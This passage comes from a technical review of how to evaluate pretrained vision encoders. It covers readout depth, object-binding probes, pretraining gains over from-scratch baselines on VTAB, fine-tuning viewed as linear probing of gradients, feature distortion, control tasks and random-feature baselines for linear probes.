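The depth of the readout mattered most for tokens that weren't already organised by object. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues compared plain DINOv2 with a version that adds Slot Attention, a module that gathers the patch tokens into a few vectors, ideally one per object. With a two-layer readout, plain DINOv2 did worse than the Slot Attention version on two of the synthetic datasets and on GQA, a set of questions about photographs. With five layers, it did almost as well. The tokens evidently contain much of the information needed to tell the objects apart, but a readout needs several steps of computation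 to use it.

DINOv2 scored 51.3% on GQA with the 15-layer readout. A readout given only the questions scored 40.6%, so a large part of the accuracy on photographs doesn't depend on the image.

### Do two patches belong to the same object?

Grouping patches into objects would make counting easy. Let s(i, j) be 1 if patches i and j belong to the same object and 0 otherwise, and count each patch as belonging with itself. For any object patch i, adding up s(i, j) over all j gives the size of its object. The number of objects is then

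Σᵢ 1 / Σⱼ s(i, j)

where i runs over the object patches. As in the earlier code for counting, each patch contributes one over its object's size.

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, tested whether frozen patch tokens contain this relation. They trained probes on pairs of tokens x and y from photographs in which people had outlined the objects. Two of the probes were

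linear:  p = σ( w · x + w · y + b )

quadratic:  p = σ( (W₁x) · (W₂y) + b )

Here p is the estimated probability that the patches belong to the same object, and σ turns a score into a probability. W₁ and W₂ reduce each token to a much shorter vector. They are the same matrix except that some rows of W₂ have the opposite sign, so swapping x and y doesn't change p.

The linear probe fails for the same reason that a linear layer can't compute XOR. Take two patches from a car, x₁ and x₂, and two from a boat, y₁ and y₂. The probe should give positive scores to the pairs (x₁, x₂) and (y₁, y₂) and negative scores to (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). But in both cases the two scores add up to

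w · x₁ + w · x₂ + w · y₁ + w · y₂ + 2b

This sum can't be both positive and negative. A quadratic probe avoids the problem by multiplying the two patches' features. If one feature is +1 on the car and −1 on the boat, the product is +1 for two patches of the same object and −1 for patches of different objects.

Most pairs in the photographs come from different objects, so always predicting "different" gives 72.6% accuracy. The table gives the quadratic probe's accuracy at each encoder's best layer.

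| Encoder | Accuracy (%) | Depth of best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 0.78 |
| Supervised ViT-L | 84.2 | 0.39 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9 | 0.65 |
| MAE ViT-L | 76.3 | 0.13 |

None of the four encoders does best at its last layer. In a test picture with several red cars, Li and colleagues found that DINOv2's middle layers separated the individual cars, while later layers increasingly grouped them together. This is a single picture, but it may help explain why readouts of earlier layers count better.

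MAE's weak same-object signal is harder to reconcile with its counting accuracy. Assran and colleagues got 90.5% on Clevr-Count with a linear probe on a large MAE encoder. Either a readout can count simple rendered shapes without this signal, or MAE encodes the signal in a form that a probe trained on cluttered photographs doesn't detect.

To test whether the signal matters, Li and colleagues used their probe to isolate the part of each DINOv2 token that carries it. They shuffled that part among the patches of an image at layer 18, then retrained a readout that outlines individual objects. Shuffling lowered the readout's overlap with the true outlines from 35.1% to 28.2% and raised the model's pretraining loss from 0.618 to 0.675. When they instead replaced that part of each token with its average over the patch's true object, the overlap rose to 37.0%.

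The ablation shows that the shuffled part contains information useful for outlining objects. It is weaker evidence that this information is the same-object relation, because the split assumes that the probe cleanly separates that relation from colour, texture and other features. Li and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and say they haven't established a causal link to performance on other tasks.

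Accuracy over all pairs also hides a limit on distance. Two random patches of the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well while rarely having to link distant ones. In *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, Singal (2026) measured how the probe's estimate changes with the distance between two patches of the same object. In DINOv3, the average probability was 0.74 for patches less than 3 steps apart on the grid and between 0.52 and 0.58 at 15 to 22 steps. The decline was nearly the same for small and large objects. It also appeared with three kinds of probe and in CLIP, and it roughly followed

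P(d) = a e^(−d/λ) + c

On photographs from the COCO dataset, λ was about 5.5 patches for DINOv3 and the floor c was about 0.43. The value of λ depends on the probe and on how one groups the distances, so it is less well established than the decline itself.

Singal also found that the probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects when they belonged to the same class. The similarity of their features explains only part of this, because a simple similarity threshold was about 5 or 6 points worse on these pairs.

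Both weaknesses would distort a count. If each patch of a 20-patch object links to only 10 patches, the formula above counts the object twice, and if the probe joins two neighbouring sheep, the formula counts them as one. These errors should have less effect on small, well-separated objects, like those in many Clevr scenes.

### Could the readout have learned the task itself?

Patch tokens retain much of the original image, so a large readout with enough labels could learn to count from them much as a new network learns to count from pixels. A high score would then be weak evidence of what pretraining contributed. Measuring usable information doesn't remove this problem, because the amount measured depends on which readouts are allowed. The objection applies especially to a 15-layer transformer readout because it is deeper than a ViT-B/16 encoder.

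One way to test how much a strong readout contributes is to give the same readout, or a better one, to a different encoder. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues trained a 20-layer readout on a VAE's features, using 320,000 images. It did worse than a two-layer readout of DINOv2's tokens trained on 40,000 images for a fifth as many steps, so a strong readout evidently can't make up for just any features. But the VAE compresses each scene to one vector, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of DINOv2's pretraining from that of having many tokens.

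Before building Head2Toe, Evci and colleagues added the features of one earlier layer to a ResNet-50's final features, choosing the layer with the best test score for each task. Average accuracy on VTAB-1k rose by 3.5 points. As a control, they replaced the earlier layer with the final features of a second pretrained ResNet-50, keeping the number of inputs to the linear readout the same. Accuracy came within 1 point of that with the best earlier layer. Most of the average gain therefore doesn't require earlier layers, although the second network adds new information as well as extra weights.

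For attentive probes, the evidence is stronger when the readout is small. *Attention, Please!* includes an attentive probe with 48 queries, a short output vector and just over 200,000 parameters. On the MAE ViT-B/16 it scores 70.3% on ImageNet, against 67.7% for a linear probe with almost four times as many parameters. The attentive probe's advantage can't come from having more parameters, though it does come from a more flexible kind of function. Another way to check how much the probe can learn by itself is to train it on random labels.

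Limiting the labels also helps, because learning to count from scratch usually takes many examples. With the same 1,000 labels per task, Evci and colleagues list Clevr-Count scores of 31.6% for a ViT-B/16 and 38.5% for a ResNet-50, both trained from random weights. The MLP of Wu and colleagues reaches 77.2% on frozen features, so pretraining must account for much of that score, unless the MLP is easier to train than a whole network. Attaching the same MLP to an encoder with random weights would test this.

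The frozen features compare much less favourably on distance. On Clevr-Dist, the MLP scores 57.7%, only slightly above the 52.5% and 54.8% of the two networks trained from random weights. On dSprites-Location, the MLP scores 72.3%, well below the 87.9% of the ResNet-50 trained from random weights.

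## What does a high fine-tuned score show about the pretrained model?

A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet's labels scored 99.8% on Clevr-Count after full fine-tuning on all 70,000 labels. Zhai and colleagues also trained the same network from random weights, and it reached 99.7%. On Clevr-Dist, the pretrained network scored 92.1% and the one trained from scratch 89.4%. The high fine-tuned scores show that a ResNet-50 can learn to count objects and judge distance from 70,000 labels, but they show almost nothing about what the encoder had learned before fine-tuning.

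### The gain over training from scratch

To find out what pretraining contributed, one has to subtract the from-scratch baseline. Let A(θ, n) be the test accuracy after training on n labels from starting weights θ. The gain from pretraining is

G(n) = A(θ₀, n) − A(θ_random, n)

where the architecture, the labels and the tuning effort are the same in both terms. The table compares the two terms for the supervised ResNet-50, using the heavier search. The group rows are unweighted averages.

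| Accuracy (%) | From scratch, 1,000 labels | Pretrained, 1,000 labels | From scratch, all labels | Pretrained, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six category tasks | 43.8 | 68.8 | 74.4 | 86.0 |
| SVHN | 82.5 | 87.0 | 97.0 | 97.5 |
| Four specialized tasks | 75.4 | 84.3 | 91.8 | 91.4 |
| Eight structured tasks | 59.8 | 64.6 | 91.5 | 94.0 |
| – Clevr-Count | 66.0 | 78.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 |
| – Clevr-Dist | 59.2 | 58.3 | 96.7 | 97.0 |
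| – KITTI-Dist | 63.8 | 73.9 | 68.4 | 81.0 |
| – SmallNORB-Elevation | 79.1 | 57.8 | 94.0 | 98.5 |

With 1,000 labels, pretraining adds 25 points on the category tasks but only about 5 on the structured ones. It adds 13 points on counting but doesn't help with distance in the same Clevr scenes. The two encoders that combined ImageNet labels with a self-supervised task gained 30 points on Clevr-Count, but on Clevr-Dist (58.1% and 56.3%) they too scored slightly below the network trained from scratch.

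Pretraining can also lower the fine-tuned score. On SmallNORB-Elevation with 1,000 labels, all three pretrained encoders in the heavier search scored about 20 to 25 points below the network trained from scratch, which reached 79.1%. That network had scored only 36.9% in the light search, so its higher score depends on finding the right settings. With all the labels, the pretrained encoders score higher than the network trained from scratch.

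With all the labels, pretraining still adds about 12 points on the category tasks, but much of that gain is due to the small datasets. Pretraining adds less than 6 points on CIFAR-100 and on Sun397, which have at least 50,000 training images each, but 22 points on Pets, which has 3,680. Among the structured tasks, KITTI-Dist has the fewest training images and the largest gain with all the labels, nearly 13 points.

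The gain from pretraining also depends on how thoroughly hyperparameters are tuned. Across all 19 tasks with 1,000 labels, the heavier search raised the from-scratch average from 42.1% to 59.2% and the supervised encoder's average from 65.6% to 71.2%, so the average gain fell from 23.5 points to 12. On Clevr-Count, the gain rose from 3 points to 13 because the light search had found poor settings for the pretrained network. Interpreting a gain therefore requires knowing both the number of labels and how the networks were tuned.

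A near-zero gain from pretraining doesn't show that the encoder lacks the relevant information. On Clevr-Count, a linear probe on the supervised encoder's frozen features gets 62%, far above chance, yet the gain from pretraining is almost zero when fine-tuning uses all the labels. With that many examples, the network can learn to count whether or not its initial features already carry some information about the count. Another measure is how many fewer labels a pretrained network needs to reach a given accuracy, but VTAB's two training-set sizes are too far apart to estimate this well.

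### Benefits that don't come from features

Even if the gain is clearly positive, the encoder may have learned nothing about the task during pretraining, because pretrained weights can be easier to train.

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested this on photographs of the retina. They trained a ResNet-50 to detect diabetic eye disease from three sets of starting weights: ordinary random weights, ImageNet weights, and random weights with the same mean and variance in each layer as the ImageNet weights. The third set keeps the scale of the pretrained weights but none of their features. The scores below are AUC, the probability that the network ranks a randomly chosen diseased eye above one that doesn't need referral.

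| Starting weights, AUC (%) | 10,000 images | 50,000 images | 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 93.3 | 95.3 | 95.9 |
| Random, with the pretrained scale | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| Pretrained | 94.8 | 95.7 | 96.0 |

With 10,000 images, the scale of the weights alone provided 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added, and it also made training much faster. A plausible reason is that the scale of a layer's weights affects how strongly the layer passes on signals and how much a training step of a given size changes it.

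The gain from pretraining also depends on the size of the network. With 5,000 images, pretraining added 2.4 points for the ResNet-50 but at most 0.3 for two convolutional networks about a third as large. Some of the ResNet-50's gain therefore reflects how hard it is to train such a large network on so few images.

Where Raghu and colleagues found that features mattered, those features could be very generic. They filled the first layer with hand-designed edge detectors, called Gabor filters, and left the other layers random. This sped up training as much as copying the pretrained first layer did.

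These results may not carry over to vision transformers. *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022) also separated the effect of weight statistics from the effect of the weights themselves. Pretraining helped a ResNet-50 little on chest X-rays and on the lymph-node images that VTAB includes, and most of the benefit came from the statistics. It helped DeiT, a vision transformer, a great deal on both, entirely through the weights themselves. On the dataset of skin photographs, which was the most like ImageNet, every architecture benefited from pretrained features.

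In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) destroyed the features in images by cutting each image into blocks and shuffling them. In the extreme case the blocks were single pixels, which keeps the distribution of pixel values but leaves no edges or objects. On photographs and clip art, the relative advantage in accuracy from pretraining shrank as the blocks got smaller, as one would expect if the network was reusing visual features. On quick line drawings, the advantage did not shrink in this way. Pretrained networks also trained at roughly the same speed whatever the block size, while networks starting from random weights slowed down sharply with small blocks. Fast fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that an encoder already had useful features.

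The pretrained weights still affect the network after fine-tuning. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) found in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that transferred features improve accuracy on new images even after fine-tuning. Neyshabur and colleagues found that averaging the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same encoder does not reduce accuracy. When two networks are trained from scratch, accuracy drops sharply as one interpolates between their weights, even if both started from the same random weights.

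Fine-tuning can change a network's final features almost completely. Neyshabur and colleagues compared a ResNet-50 before and after fine-tuning on chest X-rays, using a similarity measure (CKA) that is 1 when two sets of features are identical except for rotation and scale, and 0 when they are unrelated. The similarity was 0.62 in the first layer and 0.05 in the last stage. So an accurate fine-tuned network may retain very little of the features that a linear probe would have tested.

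### Fine-tuning as a linear probe on gradients

If fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, one can describe it as another kind of linear probe. Let f(x; θ) be one output of the whole network, with all its weights, including those of the new output layer, in θ. For a small change Δ, the first-order Taylor expansion is

f(x; θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · Δ

The gradient ∇f has one entry per weight, which measures how fast the output for image x changes as that weight increases. Pretraining and the initial output layer fix these entries, so they act as frozen features. Fine-tuning determines only Δ, which enters linearly.

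Mu, Liang and Li (2020), in *Gradients as Features for Deep Representation Learning*, separate the output layer from the encoder. Write the output as w · h(x; θ), where θ now contains only the encoder's weights, and start from w₀ and θ₀. The gradient with respect to w is the ordinary pooled feature h(x; θ₀). The expansion becomes

f(x) ≈ w · h(x; θ₀) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀),  with g(x) = ∇_θ [ w₀ · h(x; θ) ] at θ = θ₀

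In the linearised version of fine-tuning, the first term is the standard linear probe, and the second is a linear readout of one extra feature for every weight in the encoder. For a ViT-B/16, the probe uses 768 features per image, and the second term adds 85.8 million.

The extra features can contain information that the pretrained network computed and then dropped. Suppose an encoder's last step is h = u₁z₁ + u₂z₂, where z₁ indicates a dog, z₂ is the number of objects, and pretraining has set u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0. Then h equals z₁, so no readout of h can recover the count. If the head weight w₀ is 2, the gradient of the model's output w₀h with respect to u₂ is 2z₂, which is proportional to the count. Fine-tuning can restore the count with one small change, because raising u₂ by 0.5 adds exactly z₂ to the model's output.

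If fine-tuning acts like a linear readout of the network's gradient features, a high fine-tuned score would reflect what the pretrained network computes somewhere in its layers. Head2Toe applies the same idea by collecting activations from every layer. But a network with random weights has gradient features too. These features also far outnumber the training images, so a linear readout can usually fit any labels, and only its accuracy on new images is informative.

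That accuracy depends on which images have similar gradients. With squared error, one training step on image x′ changes the output for image x in proportion to

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀) · ∇f(x′; θ₀)

This quantity is the neural tangent kernel. If it is large for pairs of images with the same number of objects and small for other pairs, the network will generalise well from a few labelled counts. *A linearized framework and a new benchmark for model selection for fine-tuning* (2021) uses this to predict which pretrained model will adapt best to a task. If Θ is the matrix of kernel values for the training images and y is the vector of their labels, a large yᵀΘy, which can be calculated without fine-tuning, indicates faster training and better generalisation.

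The approximation fails when the weights move far enough for the gradients to change. It also fails if the new output layer starts at zero (w₀ = 0), because every encoder gradient is then zero and the linearised model reduces to the ordinary probe. Real fine-tuning still updates the encoder in this case, because it first changes the output layer, which makes the encoder's gradients nonzero. Mu and colleagues avoid the problem by training an ordinary probe first and using its weights as w₀.

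They expect the approximation to work for pretrained networks because the starting weights are already close to a good solution. Similarly, according to *Toward a Holistic Approach to Continual Model Merging* (2025), networks of ordinary width generally leave the linear regime during training but often stay in it during fine-tuning. Evidence from language models partly supports this. *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) places fine-tuning in the linear regime when regularisation keeps the weights near their starting values. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022) found that the kernel often solves a task about as well as fine-tuning does. But on two tasks that involve judging whether one text supports another, the fine-tuned model didn't behave much like its linear approximation, even though the kernel could sometimes solve them.

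In *LQF*, Achille, Golatkar and colleagues (2020) tested linear models against ordinary fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 on a range of image classification datasets. Compared with fine-tuning, the median error was 71% higher for a linear probe and 47% higher for a linear model on gradient features. If fine-tuning misclassified 10% of images, the linear probe would misclassify about 17% and the gradient-feature model about 15%. Taken at face value, these results mean that gradient features recover only a third of fine-tuning's advantage over the linear probe.

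Much of that shortfall came from how the linear model was trained. Achille and colleagues replaced the usual classification loss with squared error, used activation functions whose gradient never drops to zero, and adjusted the step size separately for different directions in weight space. The median error was then only 12% higher than with fine-tuning. So for most of these tasks, features fixed before fine-tuning are nearly enough to match it, provided they include the gradients. The datasets mainly test recognition, so the result may not hold for counting or estimating distance. The near-total change in the last-stage features on chest X-rays suggests that some fine-tuning goes well beyond the linear regime.

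### How fine-tuning can distort good features

Fine-tuning can also make good features worse. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) explains this with linear networks. A case with two inputs is enough to show the mechanism.

In a simple example, the correct answer is always x₁ + x₂. The pretrained encoder computes one feature, h = B₁x₁ + B₂x₂, with B₁ = B₂ = 1, so h equals the correct answer. The output layer multiplies h by a number v. In the training data, x₂ is always 0.

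A linear probe learns v = 1 and is then right for every input, including those where x₂ isn't 0. When fine-tuning starts from v = 0, the training error depends on the product vB₁, so gradient descent raises both v and B₁ until the product is 1. B₂ never changes, because x₂ = 0 throughout the training data, which makes its gradient zero. With very small steps, B₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1, and together with vB₁ = 1 this gives v ≈ 0.79 and B₁ ≈ 1.27. The fine-tuned network is right on all the training data, but for x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1 it outputs 0.79 instead of 1.

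Training has stretched the feature in the direction that the data covered and left it alone in the other, so no single v suits both. Kumar and colleagues prove a general version for two-layer linear networks with more input dimensions than the training data span. If L is the mean squared error on data of a new kind, then throughout fine-tuning

√L ≥ √σ · [ (cos α / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

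Here ε is the error in the pretrained features, k is the number of features and w* is the correct overall set of weights. σ is the mean squared size of the new data in the direction where it is smallest. α is the angle between the directions that the pretrained features use and those missing from the training data, and φ measures how far the initial output layer is from the ideal one. If the features are perfect (ε = 0) and φ isn't zero, the fine-tuned model's error is positive throughout training, so stopping early doesn't remove it. A linear probe on the same features has no error.

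The formula also suggests a remedy, making φ small before updating the encoder. This can be done by training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning from its weights. In the small example, fine-tuning would start at v = 1, where the training error is already zero, so the weights would not change.

Kumar and colleagues tested this on real networks, using six training sets and ten test sets that differed from them. In one case, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings.

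| Average accuracy (%) | Same kind of images as in training | Different kind |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe, then fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

Three of the ten test sets account for most of the probe's 7-point advantage on different images. The probe leads by 24 points on the sketch-trained task and by 18 points on each of two difficult variants of ImageNet. On the other seven, its average lead is about 1 point, and fine-tuning scores higher on two that closely replicate the training data. Large distortion therefore seems to require a large change in the images.

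The proposed mechanism also has some direct support. On a task with 17 kinds of animal, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar images by 0.0167, a small difference in the predicted direction. Training a probe before fine-tuning reduced both shifts by more than 90%. Choosing when to stop fine-tuning by accuracy on the unfamiliar images raised that accuracy slightly, to 61.3%, but the probe still scored 67.1%.

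This kind of distortion doesn't explain the VTAB results, where the test images are of the same kind as the training images. It matters when, for example, someone fine-tunes an encoder on rendered scenes, tests it on photographs, and concludes from a low score that the pretrained features were poor, because the features may have been better before fine-tuning.

### Does fine-tuning corrupt what it measures?

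In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) ask whether networks trained to predict the next state of a physical system have learned the underlying physics. They argue that researchers should test this with a linear probe, because adapting the network can overwrite what they want to measure. The networks work on simulated gas and orbits, not photographs, but the choice between linear probing and fine-tuning is the same.

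Each network was trained only to predict states. Internò and colleagues then used a linear probe or full fine-tuning to predict a different quantity, such as the total internal energy of a gas or the gravitational force on a planet. They tested both methods under conditions outside the training range. The table gives the correlation between the predicted and true values.

| Simulated system | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
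|---|---|---|
| Turbulent layer of gas | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Supernova | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Planet in orbit | 0.91 | 0.05 |

The supernova network was bad at its original task of predicting the next state, so one wouldn't expect it to represent the physics well, and the probe's poor result fits this. Fine-tuning gave a much better result, which Internò and colleagues attribute to the network learning the task from the new labels. That is probably right, although the uncertainty in the percentage error after fine-tuning (18.3 ± 18.5) is as large as the error itself. Their baselines include a linear probe on the raw inputs but not a network trained from scratch, which would have tested the explanation directly.

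The planet example shows the opposite error. The force was linearly accessible in the pretrained network, but after fine-tuning the correlation was close to zero. Someone who had seen only the fine-tuned result would have concluded that the pretrained network encoded nothing about gravity.

Internò and colleagues trace this to the fine-tuning data, in which the star always had the same mass. The pretraining data and the tests both covered many masses. In the deeper layers, CKA similarity to the original network fell below 0.2. Among the neurons whose weights changed most, the best correlations with the planet's speed and its distance from the star both fell by about 0.15, but the best correlation with mass didn't fall.

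They describe this as erasing the physics, which is too strong for a drop of 0.15. The comparison also favours the probe, because they used test-set results to choose which layer to probe. It would favour the probe even more if they trained it on the varied pretraining orbits, as they did with the readouts for the gas simulations. Fine-tuning did almost no damage in the turbulent gas. The orbit experiment is good evidence that fine-tuning on narrow data can hide information the pretrained network had, but not that it usually does.

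The orbit experiment repeats a 2025 experiment by Vafa and colleagues, which was designed to test which regularities a network relies on when it learns something new from little data. A network can encode the force in a form that a linear probe can read and still rely on something else when fine-tuned. In that case, the low fine-tuned score correctly shows that the network doesn't rely on the force, but it is misleading as a measure of whether the network's features encode it.

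Image encoders provide a case similar to the supernova example. In *Position* (2026, first posted in 2025), Gao, Huang and colleagues tested models that combine a vision encoder with a language model. The tasks were to read words formed by the arrangement of objects in a scene, distorted characters, and characters made of coloured dots. Fifteen models scored close to zero on every task. Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned different parts of one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

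| Part fine-tuned (accuracy, %) | Hidden words | Distorted characters | Coloured dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Whole model | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

Fine-tuning the vision encoder was enough to solve all three tasks, while fine-tuning the language model didn't help, so the problem lay in the encoder's output. But the improvement didn't carry over to new tasks with a different visual style. Gao and colleagues conclude that the encoder had memorised patterns specific to each task rather than learning a general ability to analyse shapes. They give no figures for the new styles, so it isn't clear how badly it failed on them.

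The scores of about 90% show that the encoder's architecture can support these tasks, but not that the pretrained encoder already contained the answers. It may have contained some of them, because the unchanged model's accuracy rose when Gao and colleagues shrank the hidden-word pictures. Shrinking makes the large letters more like ordinary text, so the encoder could perhaps already read them at a smaller size. Testing on new visual styles as well as the usual images helps to separate a general ability from one that fine-tuning has fitted to a single dataset.

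### The dispute over which score to report

Radford and colleagues preferred linear probes for CLIP because fine-tuning can mask the failures of pretraining, and the VTAB results support this when labels are plentiful. On Clevr-Count with all the labels, the supervised encoder leads the variational autoencoder by about 31 points under a linear probe but by only 1.4 points after fine-tuning. The gap shrinks because the labels are enough to learn the task without pretraining, as a network trained from scratch scores 99.7%.

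He and colleagues' results for masked autoencoders support using fine-tuning instead. A deeper decoder improved linear-probe accuracy by 8 points and fine-tuned accuracy by 0.1. By Radford and colleagues' reasoning, fine-tuning has masked a real weakness in the features from the shallow decoder. For anyone who plans to fine-tune, however, that weakness hardly matters, and choosing encoders by their probe scores would optimise for something irrelevant. The data cannot settle which measure is better, because the two groups want to know different things about the encoder.

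Zhai and colleagues want to know something else again. They define the quality of a method as its expected accuracy over many unseen tasks, given only n labelled examples of each:

score(n) = E_T [ accuracy on task T after adapting with n labels ]

VTAB's formula scores a pretrained network together with the method used to adapt it, and VTAB does not specify that method. Zhai and colleagues chose fine-tuning because it tends to work best, and they doubt that anyone would train only a linear layer in practice unless their infrastructure required it. They also object that linear probes are sensitive to details of pretraining that make little difference once the whole network is fine-tuned.

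Using few labels partly answers the worry about masking. In the light search, the supervised encoder's average lead over training from scratch is 23.5 points with 1,000 labels and 14 with all of them. Fine-tuning on few labels also takes less computation, which addresses Radford and colleagues' practical reason for preferring probes. Fine-tuning and evaluating a ResNet-50 on all of VTAB-1k took about three hours on a single GPU of the time, though searching over settings multiplies that.

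VTAB reports fine-tuned accuracy without subtracting the from-scratch baseline. Subtracting it would not change the ranking of encoders with the same architecture, because they share a baseline, but it could change the ranking of encoders with different architectures. In Evci and colleagues' comparison, the from-scratch ViT-B/16 scores 7 points below the from-scratch ResNet-50 on Clevr-Count with 1,000 labels. If pretrained versions of the two reached the same accuracy after fine-tuning, pretraining would have added 7 points more to the ViT-B/16's accuracy than to the ResNet-50's.

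## When does a successful probe show that the model represents something?

A probe's score needs baselines, just as a fine-tuned score needs a from-scratch baseline to show what pretraining contributed. Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, trained a linear readout to pick which of two pictures had more dots. It was right 85.4% of the time on features from an AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet, and 84.5% on features from one with random weights. Without the random-weight result, a reader would probably have concluded that pretraining had taught the network something about number.

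A high probe score can come from the readout itself, the number of features, something that varies with the label, or test images that are too similar to the training images. Each of these problems needs a separate check.

### Did the readout learn the task by itself?

A flexible readout can memorise its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much of a readout's score could come from memorisation. They trained readouts on the language model ELMo to label each word in a text with one of 45 parts of speech. For a control task, they randomly assigned each distinct word one of these labels, so a readout could succeed only by memorising each word's label.

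Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Readout of ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear readout and the large MLP predict parts of speech equally well, but the large MLP can learn almost any labels, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo represents. Probes on pairs of vectors, such as the quadratic one for whether two patches belong to the same object, may need the same check against random labels. Hewitt and Liang trained a pairwise probe to find the word that each word depends on grammatically, and it scored 89.0% on the real links and 82.4% on random ones.

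Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's second layer scores 96.6% on part-of-speech tagging, slightly below the first layer, but its selectivity is higher, at 31.4. This is probably because the first layer makes it easier to identify the word itself, which helps with both real and random labels.

Control tasks also have problems. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the best model for a control task is a lookup table that stores each word's label and guesses the most common label for new words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on random labels drops substantially when a model with random weights replaces the pretrained one. The control score therefore depends on the features as well as the readout's capacity to memorise.

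Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of probing in language models, adds that it isn't clear how to extend control tasks beyond properties of single words. Images raise the same difficulty because most pictures appear only once in a dataset, so memorising a random label for a training picture doesn't help with the test pictures. A control task for images would need something that recurs, such as the toys in SmallNORB, which are shown from many angles. One could give each toy a random label and test the readout on new views of it.

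Selectivity tests for memorisation, but a high value doesn't show that the encoder learned the property in training. Hewitt and Liang also tested a version of ELMo with untrained layers on top of trained word vectors. A linear readout of it scored 96.3% on parts of speech with a selectivity of 20.6. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents selectivity as the baseline for probe accuracy, and takes a high value to mean that the representation "genuinely encodes" the property, which is too strong.

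### Would any rich set of features do?

A linear probe can be accurate even on random features if there are enough of them. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) explain why and propose three further tests.

Let ψ(x; ω) be the value of one feature for image x, computed with random weights ω. For any sufficiently smooth property z(x), such as an object's position, there is a function β that assigns a weight to every possible random feature so that the weighted average over all of them is exactly the property:

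z(x) = E_ω[ β(ω) ψ(x; ω) ]

A real encoder has only d features, which are a random sample of the possible ones. A linear readout can average over that sample:

ẑ(x) = (1/d) Σᵢ β(ωᵢ) ψ(x; ωᵢ)

This works like an opinion poll, where a large enough sample gives nearly the same average as the whole population. The expected squared error is at most K²R²/d, where d is the number of features, K is the largest absolute value a feature can take, and R² is the average of β². Quadrupling the number of features therefore halves the bound on the root-mean-square error. More complicated properties have a larger R, so they need more features to guarantee the same error.

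The argument doesn't establish whether the 768 features of a ViT-B/16 are enough to decode a particular property linearly. In a simulation with two underlying quantities, Kutluozen and colleagues found that a random network about 100 features wide allowed almost perfect linear decoding.

They contrast such a network with a "linear world model", whose features are a linear function of the scene's properties, apart from a small remainder. A linear probe succeeds on both, so they examine the features directly in three ways.

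- Reverse predictivity uses the properties to predict the features. It is the share of the features' total variance that a linear function of the properties explains. Suppose one feature equals an object's position and nine unrelated features have the same variance. A probe recovers the position perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only 0.1.
- Spectral concentration looks at the directions in which the features vary most, called principal components. With 12 properties, one takes the top 12 components and averages the share of each component's variance that is linear in the properties.
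- Transfer across styles trains the readout on pictures in one visual style and tests it on another.

For most encoders, the maximum possible reverse predictivity is below 1. Linear functions of 12 properties span at most 12 dimensions, so they can't explain more of the variance in an encoder's features than its top 12 principal components do. Dividing each encoder's score by its maximum makes encoders easier to compare.

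In the simulation, two trained networks allowed perfect linear decoding. Reverse predictivity was 0.99 for the one trained with a strong penalty on large weights, 0.78 for the one trained without it, and about 0.2 for a random network. Networks with very different features can therefore get the same perfect probe score.

### Object positions in DINOv3

To test real encoders, Kutluozen and colleagues built SVG-World, a set of 10,000 computer-drawn scenes with four people and two animals. Each figure has a horizontal position and a depth, so there are 12 values to predict per scene. They drew every scene in both an underwater style and a Western style. The table compares the CLS token of the pretrained DINOv3-B/16 with that of the same network with random weights.

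| 12 object positions | Pretrained | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe R², fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Linear probe R², tuned penalty | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse predictivity | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Reverse predictivity as a share of its ceiling | 0.31 | 0.04 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation when tested on the other style | 0.46 | 0.10 |

The random-encoder baseline depends heavily on how strongly the probe penalizes large weights. Random features have much less variance than pretrained ones, so the probe needs larger weights to use them, which a fixed penalty discourages. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation doubles the random encoder's score and cuts pretraining's apparent contribution from 0.55 to 0.25.

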